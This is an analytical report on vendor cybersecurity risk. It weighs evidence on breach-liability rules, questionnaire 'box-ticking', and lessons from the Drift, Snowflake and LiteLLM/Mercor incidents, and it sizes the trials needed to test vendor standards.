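The two studies probably disagree because they count vendor breaches differently. Yaraghi and Gopal seem to have sorted breaches by the type of organisation that reported them, and counted 279 at vendors. Ignatovski also included breaches that a hospital or insurer reported but marked as involving a vendor. His yearly figures add up to 395 by the end of 2016, so roughly a hundred vendor breaches may be in the earlier study's comparison group. If hospitals began to report more of their vendors' breaches themselves after 2013,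 vendor breaches would appear to fall in Yaraghi and Gopal's count even if vendors were no more secure.

In Ignatovski's counts, vendor-involved breaches rose 56%, from about 4.0 a month before 2014 to 6.2 a month in the following six years, while all other breaches rose 68%. Vendor breaches were therefore only 7% lower than if they had risen as fast as the others. The same calculation with Yaraghi and Gopal's averages gives a 53% reduction. Chance alone could easily produce a gap of 7%. If breaches are independent, the data are consistent with anything from a 23% reduction to a 13% increase.

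Ignatovski acknowledges that the rule may have prevented a steeper increase. Vendors handled more patient data each year, so a stable share of breaches could mean that each vendor became safer. The government's records don't include how much data each vendor held, so they aren't enough to tell whether this happened.

The rule also changed which breaches organisations had to report, replacing a test based on harm to patients with what HHS called a more objective standard. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thought this made notification more likely (*New Omnibus Rule Released*, 2013). The change applied to hospitals as well as vendors, so it biases the comparison only if it affected one group more than the other. It may have, because many vendors faced direct liability for the first time.

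Other research on legal changes is less relevant to vendors. *Patient Health Record Protection Beyond the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act* (Subramanian, Sengupta and Xu, 2024) found no significant effect around the 2013 rule, but it compared states with stricter and weaker privacy laws and did not separate vendors from hospitals. *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* has a stronger design. Between 2002 and 2018, US states passed laws at different times requiring firms to tell customers about breaches, so the study could compare firms in states with such a law to firms in states that did not yet have one. Firms had significantly fewer breaches after the laws took effect. This suggests legal pressure can change security, but the laws applied to firms in general and required disclosure rather than particular controls.

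The 2013 rule is weak evidence that liability made vendors safer, since the data are consistent with either a modest benefit or none. It also doesn't test audits like SJP's, because it created legal duties without requiring an assessor to check each vendor's computers.

### How large a trial would have to be

In a trial, a customer would choose at random which vendors had to meet a standard, then count how many vendors in each group suffered a compromise within a year. If *p₁* is the yearly chance of a compromise without the standard and *p₂* the chance with it, the number of vendors needed in each group is roughly:

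*n* = 7.85 × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] ÷ (*p₁* − *p₂*)²

The 7.85 reflects the usual standards described earlier (5% and 80%).

| Yearly chance without the standard | With it | Vendors needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.8% (an 80% fall, as SJP reports) | 355 |
| 4% | 2% | 1,140 |
| 4% | 3% | 5,300 |
| 2% | 1.8% (the earlier example of assessments) | 73,000 |

The number of businesses a trial needs rises steeply as the effect gets smaller, because it depends on the inverse square of the difference between the two incident rates. An 80% fall would be easy to detect. If about 4% of its partners had an incident each year, SJP could have run a convincing trial by making a random half of them wait a year before meeting the standard. With 1,400 businesses in each group, even a halving of incidents would probably have shown up.

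Few other companies could do this alone. ProcessUnity's averages imply about 2,600 vendors per organisation, which is just enough to detect a fall from 4% to 2% but only a quarter of the number needed to detect a fall from 4% to 3%. Many companies have far fewer vendors, and most would not want to leave half of their critical vendors unchecked.

A real trial would need even more vendors. If customers learn of only half of all compromises, a fall from 4% to 3% looks like a fall from 2% to 1.5%, and each group needs about 10,800 vendors. Even if customers learn of every compromise, the measured difference would be halved if 20% of the vendors told to meet the standard failed to do so and 30% of the others met it because another customer insisted. Each group would then need about 21,000 vendors.

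Large publicly reported breaches are too rare for a trial to rely on as its outcome. HHS expected at least 200,000 vendors to need extra work to comply with the 2013 rule, and the records show about 50 vendor-involved breaches a year at the time, or at most one a year for every 4,000 vendors. A trial would need about 190,000 vendors in each group to detect even a halving of that rate.

A staggered rollout across several customers could solve most of these problems. The customers would combine their vendor lists, remove duplicates and draw lots to decide when each vendor must pass an audit. Every vendor would eventually have to pass. Assessors can't audit thousands of vendors at once anyway, and drawing lots is a fair way to decide who goes first. Each quarter, researchers would compare vendors already due to pass with those still waiting, so a general rise or fall in attacks would affect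 both groups. This design needs more vendors than one that exempts half of them for a whole year, because few would be due in the first quarter and few would still be waiting in the last.

The UK has a group of customers that could take part in such a trial. In 2024 several large banks and building societies, including Barclays, Lloyds and NatWest, agreed to explore using Cyber Essentials more widely when they check suppliers. Companies that sign the 2026 pledge will also introduce supplier requirements over time. The pledge asks them to publish the steps they have taken each year, but not how many incidents their suppliers had. Adding incident counts and randomising the order of the audits would make the rollout a test of whether the requirements reduce incidents.

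Researchers could also count a more common outcome, as the Asian experiment did. If outside scans found signs of compromise at 20% of vendors each year, a trial could detect a fall to 15% with only about 900 vendors in each group. Spam and phishing pages matter less to a customer than stolen data, so the trial would also need to track known breaches, even if there were too few for a firm conclusion.

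## The criticism that vendor assessment checks documents and not security

Most customers assess a vendor only by reading what it sends them. Critics of TPRM argue that this checks the vendor's paperwork but not its security. St. James's Place, by contrast, had outside assessors test its partners' computers. The criticism is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than its popularity suggests. The main study supporting it inferred box-ticking from US hospitals' breach records, without observing it directly.

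### The argument

The criticism has four steps:

1. Customers can't see how well a vendor protects its systems, so they ask for documents.
2. Vendors need good documents to win sales, and writing them costs less than improving security.
3. Customers judge their assessors by completed files. In ProcessUnity's survey, the most common measure of success was the number of assessments completed, and since one assessment often takes months, staff have a reason to close it.
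4. Eventually good and bad vendors submit similar files, which no longer help the customer to choose.

A hypothetical customer with 500 vendors illustrates the effect the fourth step would have. Each year, attackers have a 6% chance of compromising each of the 100 vendors with weak security and a 1% chance of compromising each of the 400 with sound security, an average of 2%. The customer drops every vendor that fails its check, and 95% of the sound vendors pass.

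| Situation | Weak vendors that pass | Still weak, among those that pass | Average chance of compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | – | 20% | 2.0% |
| Most weak vendors fail | 40% | 10% | 1.5% |
| Another 50 weak vendors learn to write better answers | 90% | 19% | 2.0% |
| Another 50 weak vendors fix their security | 90% | 9% | 1.4% |

In the third row, the check costs as much as before and achieves almost nothing. But the third and fourth rows have the same pass rate, so the customer can't tell from its own files which row applies. Researchers call the situation in the third row symbolic adoption, where an organisation takes up a practice for appearances. The fourth row shows substantive adoption, where the practice changes how people work.

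### The critics

In April 2025, Patrick Opet, the chief information security officer of JPMorgan Chase, published *An open letter to third-party suppliers*. He asked suppliers to provide continuous evidence that their controls work, rather than "simply relying on annual compliance checks". SC Media's *Why JP Morgan Chase's Patrick Opet's letter at RSAC hit a nerve* describes the letter as one of the most discussed events at that year's RSA security conference.

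Only that one sentence of the letter is about assessment. Most of the rest is about how online software connects to customers' systems. Opet gives the example of an AI calendar tool with access to a company's email. Anyone who compromised the tool could read the email too. He urges customers to reject such connections until vendors offer something better. This is mainly an argument for lowering *a*, the chance that a compromise at a vendor reaches the customer.

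JPMorgan Chase also still gives its suppliers written rules, the *Supplier Minimum Control Requirements*, which it updated in December 2025. Opet seems to want supplier assessments to continue, but with better evidence.

Under a Biden-era policy, US federal agencies had to obtain a security form from software producers before using certain products. Producers attested to their own security on the form, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026). The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) dropped the requirement in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), calling the process "unproven and burdensome" and saying it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Security experts were dismayed, according to Cyber Daily's *Trump administration rescinds 'unproven and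 burdensome' Biden-era secure software initiative* (2026).

OMB cites no evidence that the forms had failed. It is fair to call them "unproven", but the tailored assessments that OMB now wants agencies to design are equally unproven.

Some critics have a commercial interest in this argument. Haydn Brooks, whose company Risk Ledger offers an alternative to traditional assessments, attacks "compliance-led box ticking" in Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025). The complaint also predates the current wave of vendor breaches. The risk consultancy Kroll (2014) recalls its earlier warning that hospitals were overemphasising a "checklist" mentality.

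### The sociology behind it

The idea comes from the sociologists Meyer and Rowan, who argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations adopt practices society considers proper, such as personnel departments or safety programmes, and gain legitimacy from them whether or not they work. Because following the official rules to the letter often gets in the way of the work, organisations let staff depart from them and avoid inspecting what staff do too closely. They rely instead on what Meyer and Rowan call "a logic of confidence and good faith".

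TPRM fits this description closely. A bank with a complete file on every vendor has something to show its examiners, and the vendor has something to show its next customer. Both benefit even if nobody's security improves, and neither has much reason to look for problems. Meyer and Rowan also point out that using accepted techniques helps an organisation avoid claims of negligence, which matters a lot to a company that has just lost its customers' data.

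But the theory only explains how an ineffective programme could survive. It can't show how many programmes are ineffective, because a practice that works would also spread and win approval.

### The hospital study

Angst, Block and colleagues (2017), in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, looked for symbolic adoption in breach data, which they compare to a house with an alarm sticker in the window and no alarm. Their data covers 3,998 to 5,882 US hospitals a year from 2005 to 2013, about 80% of the total. For each year, they counted how many of ten security technologies, such as firewalls, encryption and fingerprint scanners, each hospital had. They also checked whether it had a publicly reported breach, and found 938 breaches in all.

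Hospitals with more technologies had more breaches, the opposite of what the researchers expected. In 2005, each additional technology was associated with about 41% higher odds of a breach, and this difference seemed to grow slightly over time.

Angst and colleagues suspected that this average concealed two kinds of hospital, so they used a growth mixture model. Each hospital has a record of up to nine yes-or-no entries, one per year. The model assumes that hospitals belong to two hidden groups and that each group has its own curve of breach risk over time. No one tells the software which hospital is in which group. It adjusts the two curves, and each hospital's probability of belonging to either group, until they fit the actual records as well as possible. In simplified form, each group's curve is:

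log odds of a breach = *k* + *b* × technologies + (*c* + *d* × technologies) × years since 2005

The four numbers *k*, *b*, *c* and *d* can differ between the groups. The likelihood of a breach rose steeply in one group, while in the other it rose in the first year and then stayed roughly flat.

Hospitals in the rising group were more likely than those in the flat group to be older, smaller, for-profit, faith-based, non-teaching, part of a smaller hospital chain, and slow to adopt new technology. The team had used organisational theory to predict six of these seven characteristics for symbolic adopters, so it interpreted the rising group as symbolic adopters and the flat group as substantive ones. The exception was teaching status, because the team had expected teaching hospitals to be symbolic adopters. Corey Angst told Roddel (2018), in *Greater IT security does not equal fewer cyberattacks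 for hospitals, study shows*, that new technology has to come with training and changes in procedures.

### Whether the rising group ticked boxes

The model formed the groups from the breach records alone, and nobody visited the hospitals to see how they used their technology. The "symbolic adopters" therefore had more breaches over time partly because of how the group was defined. A hospital with excellent security but bad luck in 2012 and 2013 would probably be placed in the symbolic group.

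The six correct predictions are the best evidence for the label, since they use information from outside the breach records. But most of these characteristics could affect breaches in other ways. Older hospitals may have older computers, for example, and small ones may have no security staff.

For-profit status had by far the strongest link to being in the symbolic group, with about 80 times the odds. This may result from how Angst and colleagues counted breaches. For-profit hospitals tend to belong to large chains, and when a chain had a breach, they recorded one at every hospital in it, reasoning that most hospitals use a patient index shared across the chain. The 938 breaches are therefore not separate incidents. The yearly totals jump from 9 in 2005 to 202 in 2006 and then fall to 37, as a breach or two at very large chains would produce.

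The symbolic group is also small. By 2013, its likelihood of a breach in the model is about 38 percentage points higher than the other group's. Only 2.1% of hospitals had a recorded breach that year, so if the model fits the data, the symbolic group can't contain more than about 5% of hospitals, or roughly 320. A few for-profit chains with breaches late in the period could make up much of the group. The finding that symbolic hospitals belong to smaller chains counts against this, but for-profit status and chain size overlap so much that the model may not separate them well.

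Shared breaches also make the results less certain than they look, because the model treats hospitals in the same chain as independent.

A more basic problem is that the study doesn't show what its abstract concludes, that symbolic adoption makes security technology less effective. The published coefficients give the change in the odds of a breach that went with each additional technology:

| Year | Symbolic group | Substantive group |
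|---|---|---|
| 2005 | −11% | +46% |
| 2009 | +13% | +58% |
| 2013 | +45% | +71% |

In every year of the study, each additional technology was associated with a worse change in the odds of a breach in the substantive group than in the symbolic group. By 2013 the increase in percentage points was larger in the symbolic group, but that was because its hospitals were much more likely to have a breach to begin with. The substantive group's flat curve therefore can't be a sign that its technology was working.

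The conclusion depends on *d*, which measures how fast the link between technology and breaches got worse. *d* is 0.061 in the symbolic group and 0.020 in the other. The first is borderline significant (p = 0.052) and the second is not, but this doesn't show that the two differ. If the two estimates are independent, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 22% of the time.

### Why better-equipped hospitals had more breaches

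The simplest explanation is that bigger hospitals have more technology, more staff who can make mistakes and more records to steal. In a separate study reported by Security Magazine, the median size was 262 beds for hospitals that had a breach and 134 for those that didn't. Angst and colleagues used size to predict which group a hospital belonged to, but didn't adjust for it when they linked technology to breaches.

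Better-equipped hospitals may also detect more of their breaches. Angst and colleagues cite an estimate that organisations discover only one breach in ten. If an intrusion detection system, one of the ten technologies, raised that to 1.5 in ten, recorded breaches would rise by 50% even if the real number stayed the same, which is more than the 41% in the study.

Reverse causation is also possible, because the model uses each hospital's average number of technologies over the whole period, including any it bought after a breach. The researchers tested whether technology in one year predicted breaches in later years, then whether breaches predicted later technology, and found little difference. They took this as evidence against reverse causation, but the same result would be expected if something stable, such as size, affects both. A later study of 260 US-listed firms, *Where is IT in Information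 Security*, found that investment and breaches influence each other. It also found that spending on security measures may not prevent breaches unless firms combine it with greater awareness of threats and countermeasures.

The study covers hospitals' own security, not their vendors'. It is still relevant to vendor assessment, because questionnaires about whether a vendor has a firewall and encrypts its data collect much the same information as the researchers' count. If the count still failed to predict fewer breaches after proper adjustment for size and detection, customers would have good reason to doubt their questionnaires. Without that adjustment, the study is consistent with the criticism but adds little support for it.

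### Voluntary and mandated security

Vendors usually improve their paperwork because a customer demands it. In *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (2014), Kwon and Johnson studied whether security investment achieves less when outside pressure prompts it. They followed 2,386 US hospitals over five years (Eric Johnson, *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data*, 2013) and separated proactive investments, made before any breach, from reactive ones, made afterwards.

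In a version of the analysis based on the estimated cost of each hospital's security controls, each unit of proactive spending reduced the rate of security failures by 4% (a factor of 0.960). Reactive spending had no significant effect. Where a law put pressure on hospitals, the reduction from proactive spending was only 0.9% (0.960 × 1.032 = 0.991). Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*, a course summary of the study, suggests this may be because an organisation facing a mandate works towards the requirement instead of analysing its own threats.

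This supports the critics, because a customer's assessment is also outside pressure. But the same table also shows that hospitals under a law had far fewer failures, which supports the other side. The rate was about 79% lower for a hospital with no measured spending, but the difference shrinks as spending grows, so it is smaller for a typical hospital. A mandate could make each dollar less effective and still reduce total failures.

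Neither result is firm. The loss of benefit under a law has a p-value of about 0.06 in an ordinary two-sided test. The comparison of proactive and reactive spending is also biased, because only hospitals that have already had a breach can have reactive spending, and DSIT's survey suggests that organisations with one harmful incident are much more likely to have another. Kwon and Johnson included a correction for self-selection, but it may not remove all of this bias.

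A later study by the same researchers is closer to vendor assessment because it examines an attestation. US hospitals could attest that they made "meaningful use" of electronic health records, under a programme that also required them to protect the data. *Meaningful Healthcare Security* (Kwon and Johnson, 2018) matched hospitals that attested with similar ones that didn't, and compared how their breaches changed. Hospitals that attested had fewer external breaches in the short term, with no further improvement the next year. Their accidental breaches by insiders rose at first and later fell. The study found no link between attestation and malicious breaches by insiders.

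The fall in external breaches suggests that attestation was more than paperwork. The lack of further improvement could mean that hospitals stopped working on security once they had attested, as critics would expect, or that they had made a one-off improvement and kept it. Hospitals also chose when to attest, and matching can't account for unmeasured differences between them. Still, this design suits the question better than the growth mixture model does, and its results are mildly favourable to attestation.

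### What assessment can do even if the files are poor

A minimum standard can be useful even if it doesn't separate good vendors from excellent ones. In the earlier illustration, the whole benefit comes from dropping the worst vendors or getting them to improve. Some evidence for this comes from hospitals. An earlier study by Kwon and Johnson, described by Kroll, found that complying with regulations improved the protection of patient data among the worst performers. Hospitals that kept a security plan and updated it regularly got far more from their spending. But a minimum standard only helps if the customer is willing to reject vendors or make them fix problems first.

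The criticism also applies much more to self-reports than to audits like those at St. James's Place. OMB's decision concerned self-attestation, so it shouldn't be treated as a judgment on hands-on audits. Many certificates and SOC reports fall between the two, because an outside assessor examines the vendor but the vendor chooses and pays the assessor. The allegations against the compliance firm Delve have raised doubts about whether customers can trust such documents.

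An assessment also produces an inventory and a contract, which can be valuable even when a vendor's answers are wrong. Opet reports that JPMorgan Chase had to isolate certain compromised providers over the previous three years. A company can do that quickly only if it knows which of its systems each provider can reach. When OMB dropped the attestation rule, it kept the requirement that agencies maintain a complete inventory. It also lets agencies require producers by contract to supply a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a product. When somebody discovers a flaw in a component, an agency with these lists can look up which of its products contain that component.

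This is a good defence of inventories and contracts, but not of long questionnaires. A customer could keep its inventory and contracts, ask ten questions instead of 200, and spend the time saved on access limits. The criticism is most convincing as an argument for that change.

### Findings that would decide between the two views

Customers could test the criticism directly, because the two views predict different results.

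| Test | If assessments check only documents | If they also check security |
|---|---|---|
| Compare later compromises at vendors with high and low scores | Similar rates | Fewer at high scorers |
| Inspect a random sample of vendors that claim to have a control | Many don't have it, or barely use it | Most have it and use it |
| Scan vendors before and after a customer reports a weakness to them | The answers improve but the scans don't | Both improve |

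Researchers could run the first test with only old assessment files and a separate record of vendor compromises. To distinguish a yearly compromise rate of 3% among low scorers from 1.5% among high scorers, they would need about 1,530 vendors in each group, or all the assessed vendors of about four average organisations in ProcessUnity's survey. They would have to compare vendors of similar size, for the same reason as in the hospital study. A difference would refute the fourth step of the criticism, because organisations could still use the files to tell good vendors from bad ones. It wouldn't prove that assessments make vendors safer, since well-run vendors may score better anyway.

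Inspections would directly measure symbolic adoption, which Angst and colleagues could only infer. The inspectors shouldn't know how a vendor scored, and the vendor shouldn't have time to prepare. A customer could inspect vendors before and after making a control a condition of sale. If more vendors then claimed the control but no more used it, the critics would be right about that control.

OMB's policy change allows another test, because agencies may now keep or drop the attestation form. Researchers could compare producers that still have to attest for at least one agency with producers that no longer attest for any, and check whether serious flaws in the two groups' products followed the same trend before January 2026. Comparing agencies instead would probably be a mistake, because they buy the same software and would share any improvement.

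## Why some customers of a breached vendor were not harmed

When attackers compromise a vendor with hundreds of customers, the vendor's failure is the same for all of them. If only some customers lose data, the difference must come from something else, such as how they set up the connection, what data the connection could reach, or whether the attackers tried to attack them. Comparing customers is therefore a good way to study *a*, the chance that a compromise at a vendor reaches the customer, but it can't show whether vendor assessments make a compromise less likely.

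### The Drift thefts

Salesloft's Drift is a chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential buyers. It connects to a company's customer records in Salesforce with a token, a string of characters that lets one program access another without a password.

Attackers got into Salesloft's systems as early as March 2025 and later obtained the tokens of Drift's customers, according to CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks*. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) say the data thefts took place from 8 to 18 August in Google's account of its investigation, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all the tokens on 20 August.

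It isn't clear how many customers lost data. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of over 700 "potentially impacted" organisations. CyberScoop uses the same number for customers targeted, Forrester's *The Abyss Of The Salesloft-Salesforce Breach May Reach The Challenger Deep* for companies that use Drift, and the login company Okta for organisations compromised. Nearly 40 companies had come forward when CyberScoop counted. If Drift had about 700 customers, the share that lost data could be anywhere from 6% to nearly all of them, so the campaign provides very little evidence about the average *a*.

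More than 20 of the companies that came forward sell security products. The tracking site *Salesloft Drift Breach* lists Zscaler, Proofpoint, CyberArk and Tenable among them. Palo Alto Networks' *Salesforce-Connected Third-Party Drift Application Incident Response* (2025) confirms that the company lost mostly business contacts, sales account data and basic support case data.

Attackers copied the text of support cases from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, which later found 104 of its own access tokens in that text (Cloudflare, 2025). The final copying took just over three minutes and ended six days before Salesforce and Salesloft told Cloudflare about it, so a breach-notice clause could not have prevented the theft. Monitoring had a better chance of preventing it, because the attackers first logged in five days before the final copying.

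Security companies probably check their vendors more thoroughly than most firms do. Sam Curry, chief information security officer at the security company Zscaler, told CyberScoop that Drift, the breached vendor, had passed Zscaler's security questionnaire and "probably hundreds, if not thousands of others".

### What Okta did differently

Okta also used Drift. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports that the company's logs showed only failed attempts to enter its Salesforce account with a stolen Drift token. Okta says the most important reason they failed was a restriction on which network addresses could connect.

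To set up such a restriction, the customer gets the internet addresses the vendor's servers connect from and enters them in Salesforce's settings. Salesforce then refuses requests from any other address, even if the token is valid. The attackers connected from other addresses, so the token didn't work for them.

Few companies do this for every connection. Okta's chief security officer, David Bradbury, told CyberScoop that it can take days or weeks of testing and needs input from each vendor. Many online products don't offer the setting.

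Zscaler told CyberScoop afterwards that it had learned the importance of such limits. It had stopped using Drift in July, for unrelated reasons, but the token was still active when the attackers struck. Zscaler had deliberately delayed retiring the token to make sure that nothing still used it, and planned to do so by the end of August. Revoking it in July would have prevented the theft. SpyCloud's *Security incident involving a third-party application* describes the company as a former customer of Salesloft and Drift, yet attackers may have reached its data too. These two cases are good evidence for prompt offboarding, which is part of any standard vendor risk programme.

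The harm from a breach also depended on how much data the customer kept in Salesforce. Dynatrace, a software company on the tracking site's list, was breached but doesn't keep support cases there, and it lost only business contact details.

Okta was again unharmed when attackers stole tokens from another vendor, Gainsight, in a campaign that began in October 2025. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) credits the same controls. This is weaker evidence than the Drift case because Okta doesn't mention any attempt to use its Gainsight token.

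Some companies were affected by more than one vendor breach. In June 2026, attackers stole customers' tokens from Klue, a market intelligence company, according to its chief executive's statement in a Klue update quoted by The Hacker News (2026). eSecurity Planet's *Klue Breach Exposes Salesforce Data at Cybersecurity Firms* lists HackerOne, Tanium and Sprout Social among the victims, and all three had also reported being affected by the Drift thefts. After those thefts, Sprout Social cut its connection to Drift, cancelled the connection's tokens and audited its Salesforce credentials, but these steps would not limit where another vendor's token could be used.

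Repeated harm to the same customers suggests that lasting differences between customers matter. But one such difference is just how many outside tools a company connects to Salesforce, since each adds another chance for a breach. Good knowledge of vendor risk did not guarantee safety either. OneTrust (2026), which sells software for managing vendor risk, also found unauthorised activity in its Salesforce account through Klue.

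### The Snowflake thefts

From April 2024, criminals used stolen passwords to log in to the accounts of companies that stored data with Snowflake. They copied the data and tried to extort the owners. Computer Weekly's *More than 160 Snowflake customers hit in targeted data theft spree* names Santander and Ticketmaster among the victims.

Snowflake and Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, notified about 165 customers that they might be exposed, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The attackers had accessed more than 100 accounts. The notified customers were about 1.7% of Snowflake's 9,822.

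Mandiant found that the accounts involved in the thefts did not have MFA, their stolen passwords still worked, and no network rules limited logins to trusted locations. Some of the passwords dated from 2020.

To judge how much MFA mattered, we would also need to know how many customers without it were not harmed. Still, 100 victims are unlikely to all lack MFA by chance. Even if 95% of comparable accounts lacked it, a random sample of 100 would all lack it only about once in 170 draws. It is also clear how MFA would protect an account, since a password alone would not be enough to log in.

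But Snowflake's customers, unlike Drift's, did not share a vendor failure. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2025 Report* (2025) found no evidence of a breach at Snowflake. The stolen passwords came mostly from malware on computers used by customers' employees and contractors. A customer with no stolen passwords was safe from this campaign whatever its settings, so most of the roughly 9,700 customers that Snowflake did not notify may have escaped for that reason. Mandiant's analysis, quoted by TechTarget, found that credentials had previously been exposed for at least 79.7% of the accounts the attackers used.

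The attackers also seem to have looked for poorly protected accounts. A joint statement by Snowflake, Mandiant and the security company CrowdStrike describes a campaign aimed at users with single-factor authentication. The victims were therefore not a random sample of customers without MFA, though this doesn't undermine the case for using it.

| | Drift, 2025 | Snowflake, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What the attackers used | Tokens stolen from the vendor | Passwords stolen from customers' staff and contractors |
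| Organisations involved | Over 700 potentially affected | About 165 notified, over 100 accessed |
| Role of MFA | None, because a token bypasses the login | Missing on the affected accounts |
| Role of network restrictions | Stopped the attempts at Okta | Missing on the affected accounts |

MFA would have stopped an attacker with a stolen Snowflake password but not one with a stolen Drift token. Network restrictions would have hindered both campaigns. To lower *a*, a customer therefore needs to restrict connections between programs as well as the accounts that people log in to.

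### Whether the restriction made the difference

An unharmed customer is informative only if the attackers tried to reach it, and a company that reports just that it lost nothing may never have been targeted. *a* is the probability that the attackers try a given customer multiplied by the probability that they succeed if they try. Access limits mainly affect the second probability. Okta's case is useful because its logs record attempts, which Okta matched against the signs of the attack that Google had published.

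Deliberate targeting probably doesn't explain why Okta escaped. The Hacker News reported in 2025 that investigators considered the Drift campaign opportunistic, and a Google analyst told Cybersecurity Dive that the attackers had automated the theft for each target. Bradbury hypothesizes that one script tried all the customers.

That also means the restriction faced a fairly easy test. Okta saw only a short burst of attempts, whereas the attackers returned to Cloudflare's account over several days and spent hours exploring it. They seem to have moved on quickly from customers whose tokens didn't work and concentrated on the others. If every Drift customer had restricted its connection, the attackers would have had a much stronger reason to look for a way around the restriction. An address restriction doesn't block requests sent from the vendor's own servers, and these attackers had already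 been inside Drift's cloud systems. The restriction therefore probably protected Okta better than it would protect customers if they all used it.

Publication is another source of bias. Companies that lose data often have to tell their customers, while those that lose nothing can stay silent. Okta had a reason to speak up because it sells login security and used its statement to promote an industry standard it supports. Other companies with similar restrictions may have lost data anyway, perhaps because they had entered the wrong addresses or missed a connection. Tokens stolen from Klue could open connections to nine platforms, including Google Drive and Slack, according to a *Cybersecurity Alert* from FINRA, which oversees US brokers. A restriction set only in Salesforce would not protect the other eight.

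Okta may also be better run than other Drift customers. In the Maryland study, such a difference could have produced the whole result. It is a smaller problem here because Okta could see where the attack stopped. Good staff training or fast patching wouldn't make Salesforce refuse a valid token, but an address restriction would. Management quality matters more when predicting whether the restriction would protect an average company, which might not set it up as carefully or keep it up to date.

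There is good evidence that the restriction stopped these attempts, though it rests on Okta's own account. There is no good estimate of how much such restrictions would lower *a* across all customers and vendors.

Salesforce could probably estimate the effect of address restrictions from its logs and its customers' settings. Among customers whose Drift tokens the attackers tried, it would compare how often those with and without a restriction lost data. If 90% of attempts succeeded without a restriction and 45% with one, roughly 15 customers in each group would be enough to detect the difference. A trial of vendor standards would need far more, because harm is rare unless attackers have already compromised the vendor.

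### What this says about questionnaires

Curry's remark does not prove that questionnaires are ineffective. A vendor that fails its customers' checks may lose those customers, so the vendors in a comparison like this will mostly be ones that passed. If a company has 500 vendors and its questionnaire cuts each vendor's yearly chance of being compromised from 2% to 1%, attackers would still compromise about five of them a year, and all five would have passed the questionnaire.

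The comparison also leaves out any company that assessed Drift and rejected it. The assessment would have protected that company from the breach, but the company wouldn't appear in a list of Drift's customers. The Drift case shows that a vendor can pass a questionnaire and still be breached, but it can't show whether questionnaires reduce the number of compromised vendors.

Okta's experience supports asking vendors, before signing a contract, which access controls they offer, because Okta's own access limits depended partly on those controls. Since late 2023, Okta has required its critical online providers to support certain controls, including address restrictions for connections between programs. Before the attacks, Drift and Gainsight had both declared the addresses they used, and Salesforce let customers block all others.

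Snowflake did not announce a policy setting that let administrators require MFA for all users until July 2024, after the thefts. It has since made MFA the default for people who use new accounts. A customer that had asked about this setting earlier would have learned about its own exposure. The answer is easier to verify than most questionnaire answers because the customer can try to switch the setting on.

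## Vendor breaches at AI developers

Between November 2025 and October 2026, several security incidents at vendors affected, or may have affected, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The published accounts mostly describe how each incident happened. They leave out what the developers had checked before hiring these vendors, so outsiders can't tell whether a vendor risk programme failed or was never applied.

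### The Mercor breach

Mercor, a start-up in San Francisco, pays doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts to produce and grade material for training AI models. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). To do this work, Mercor has to know something about what each customer wants its models to learn, and the customer's competitors would like to know this too.

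The attack passed through two other pieces of software before it reached Mercor. One was Trivy, a security scanner that attackers had tampered with. The other was LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to AI services. LiteLLM ran Trivy automatically as part of preparing its releases. LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, blame three weaknesses in that process:

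- Every step ran in one shared environment, so the scanner could read secrets meant for other steps.
- Those secrets included long-lived passwords for publishing new releases.
- LiteLLM had not fixed which version of Trivy it used, so it picked up the tampered one.

On 24 March 2026, the attackers used the stolen passwords to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public store for Python software. PyPI blocked them after about 40 minutes. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) instead gives the date as 27 March, and the software company TierZero (2026) says on its blog that the versions were available for three hours. LiteLLM's own timeline is probably the most reliable, since it gives the upload time to the minute.

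The malicious code collected cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials from any computer that ran it. It may have exposed the credentials of more than 2,500 organisations, according to *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026).

Mercor told Nolan that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, then claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data, and it published samples. Mercor did not answer Nolan's questions about the gang's claims. Stolen LiteLLM credentials are the obvious explanation for the apparent theft, especially as security researchers think TeamPCP, the group they link to the LiteLLM attack, has been working with Lapsus$.

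The Next Web reports, based on court filings and the hackers' claims, that the stolen data consisted of 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. These total slightly more than four terabytes. The court filings may not be independent evidence, because people suing over a breach often have to rely on the hackers' claims.

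None of those categories is the AI developers' own material. A Wired report, summarised by The Next Web, raised the fear that Mercor lost its customers' training methods, but this has not been confirmed.

| Point | Status |
|---|---|
| Attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM | Confirmed by LiteLLM |
| The LiteLLM attack affected Mercor | Confirmed by Mercor |
| Lapsus$ took about four terabytes | Claimed by Lapsus$, which published samples |
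| The theft exposed the Social Security numbers of over 40,000 people | Alleged, not confirmed by Mercor |
| The theft exposed AI developers' training methods | Reported as possible |
| Meta paused its work with Mercor | Reported by Wired; Meta made no public statement at the time |
| OpenAI investigated but kept its projects going | Stated by OpenAI |

### What happened to Mercor afterwards

Meta had not resumed work with Mercor by late July, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese article that draws on reporting by The Information. OpenAI and Anthropic were still among Mercor's main customers. Neither company seems to have published the results of any investigation.

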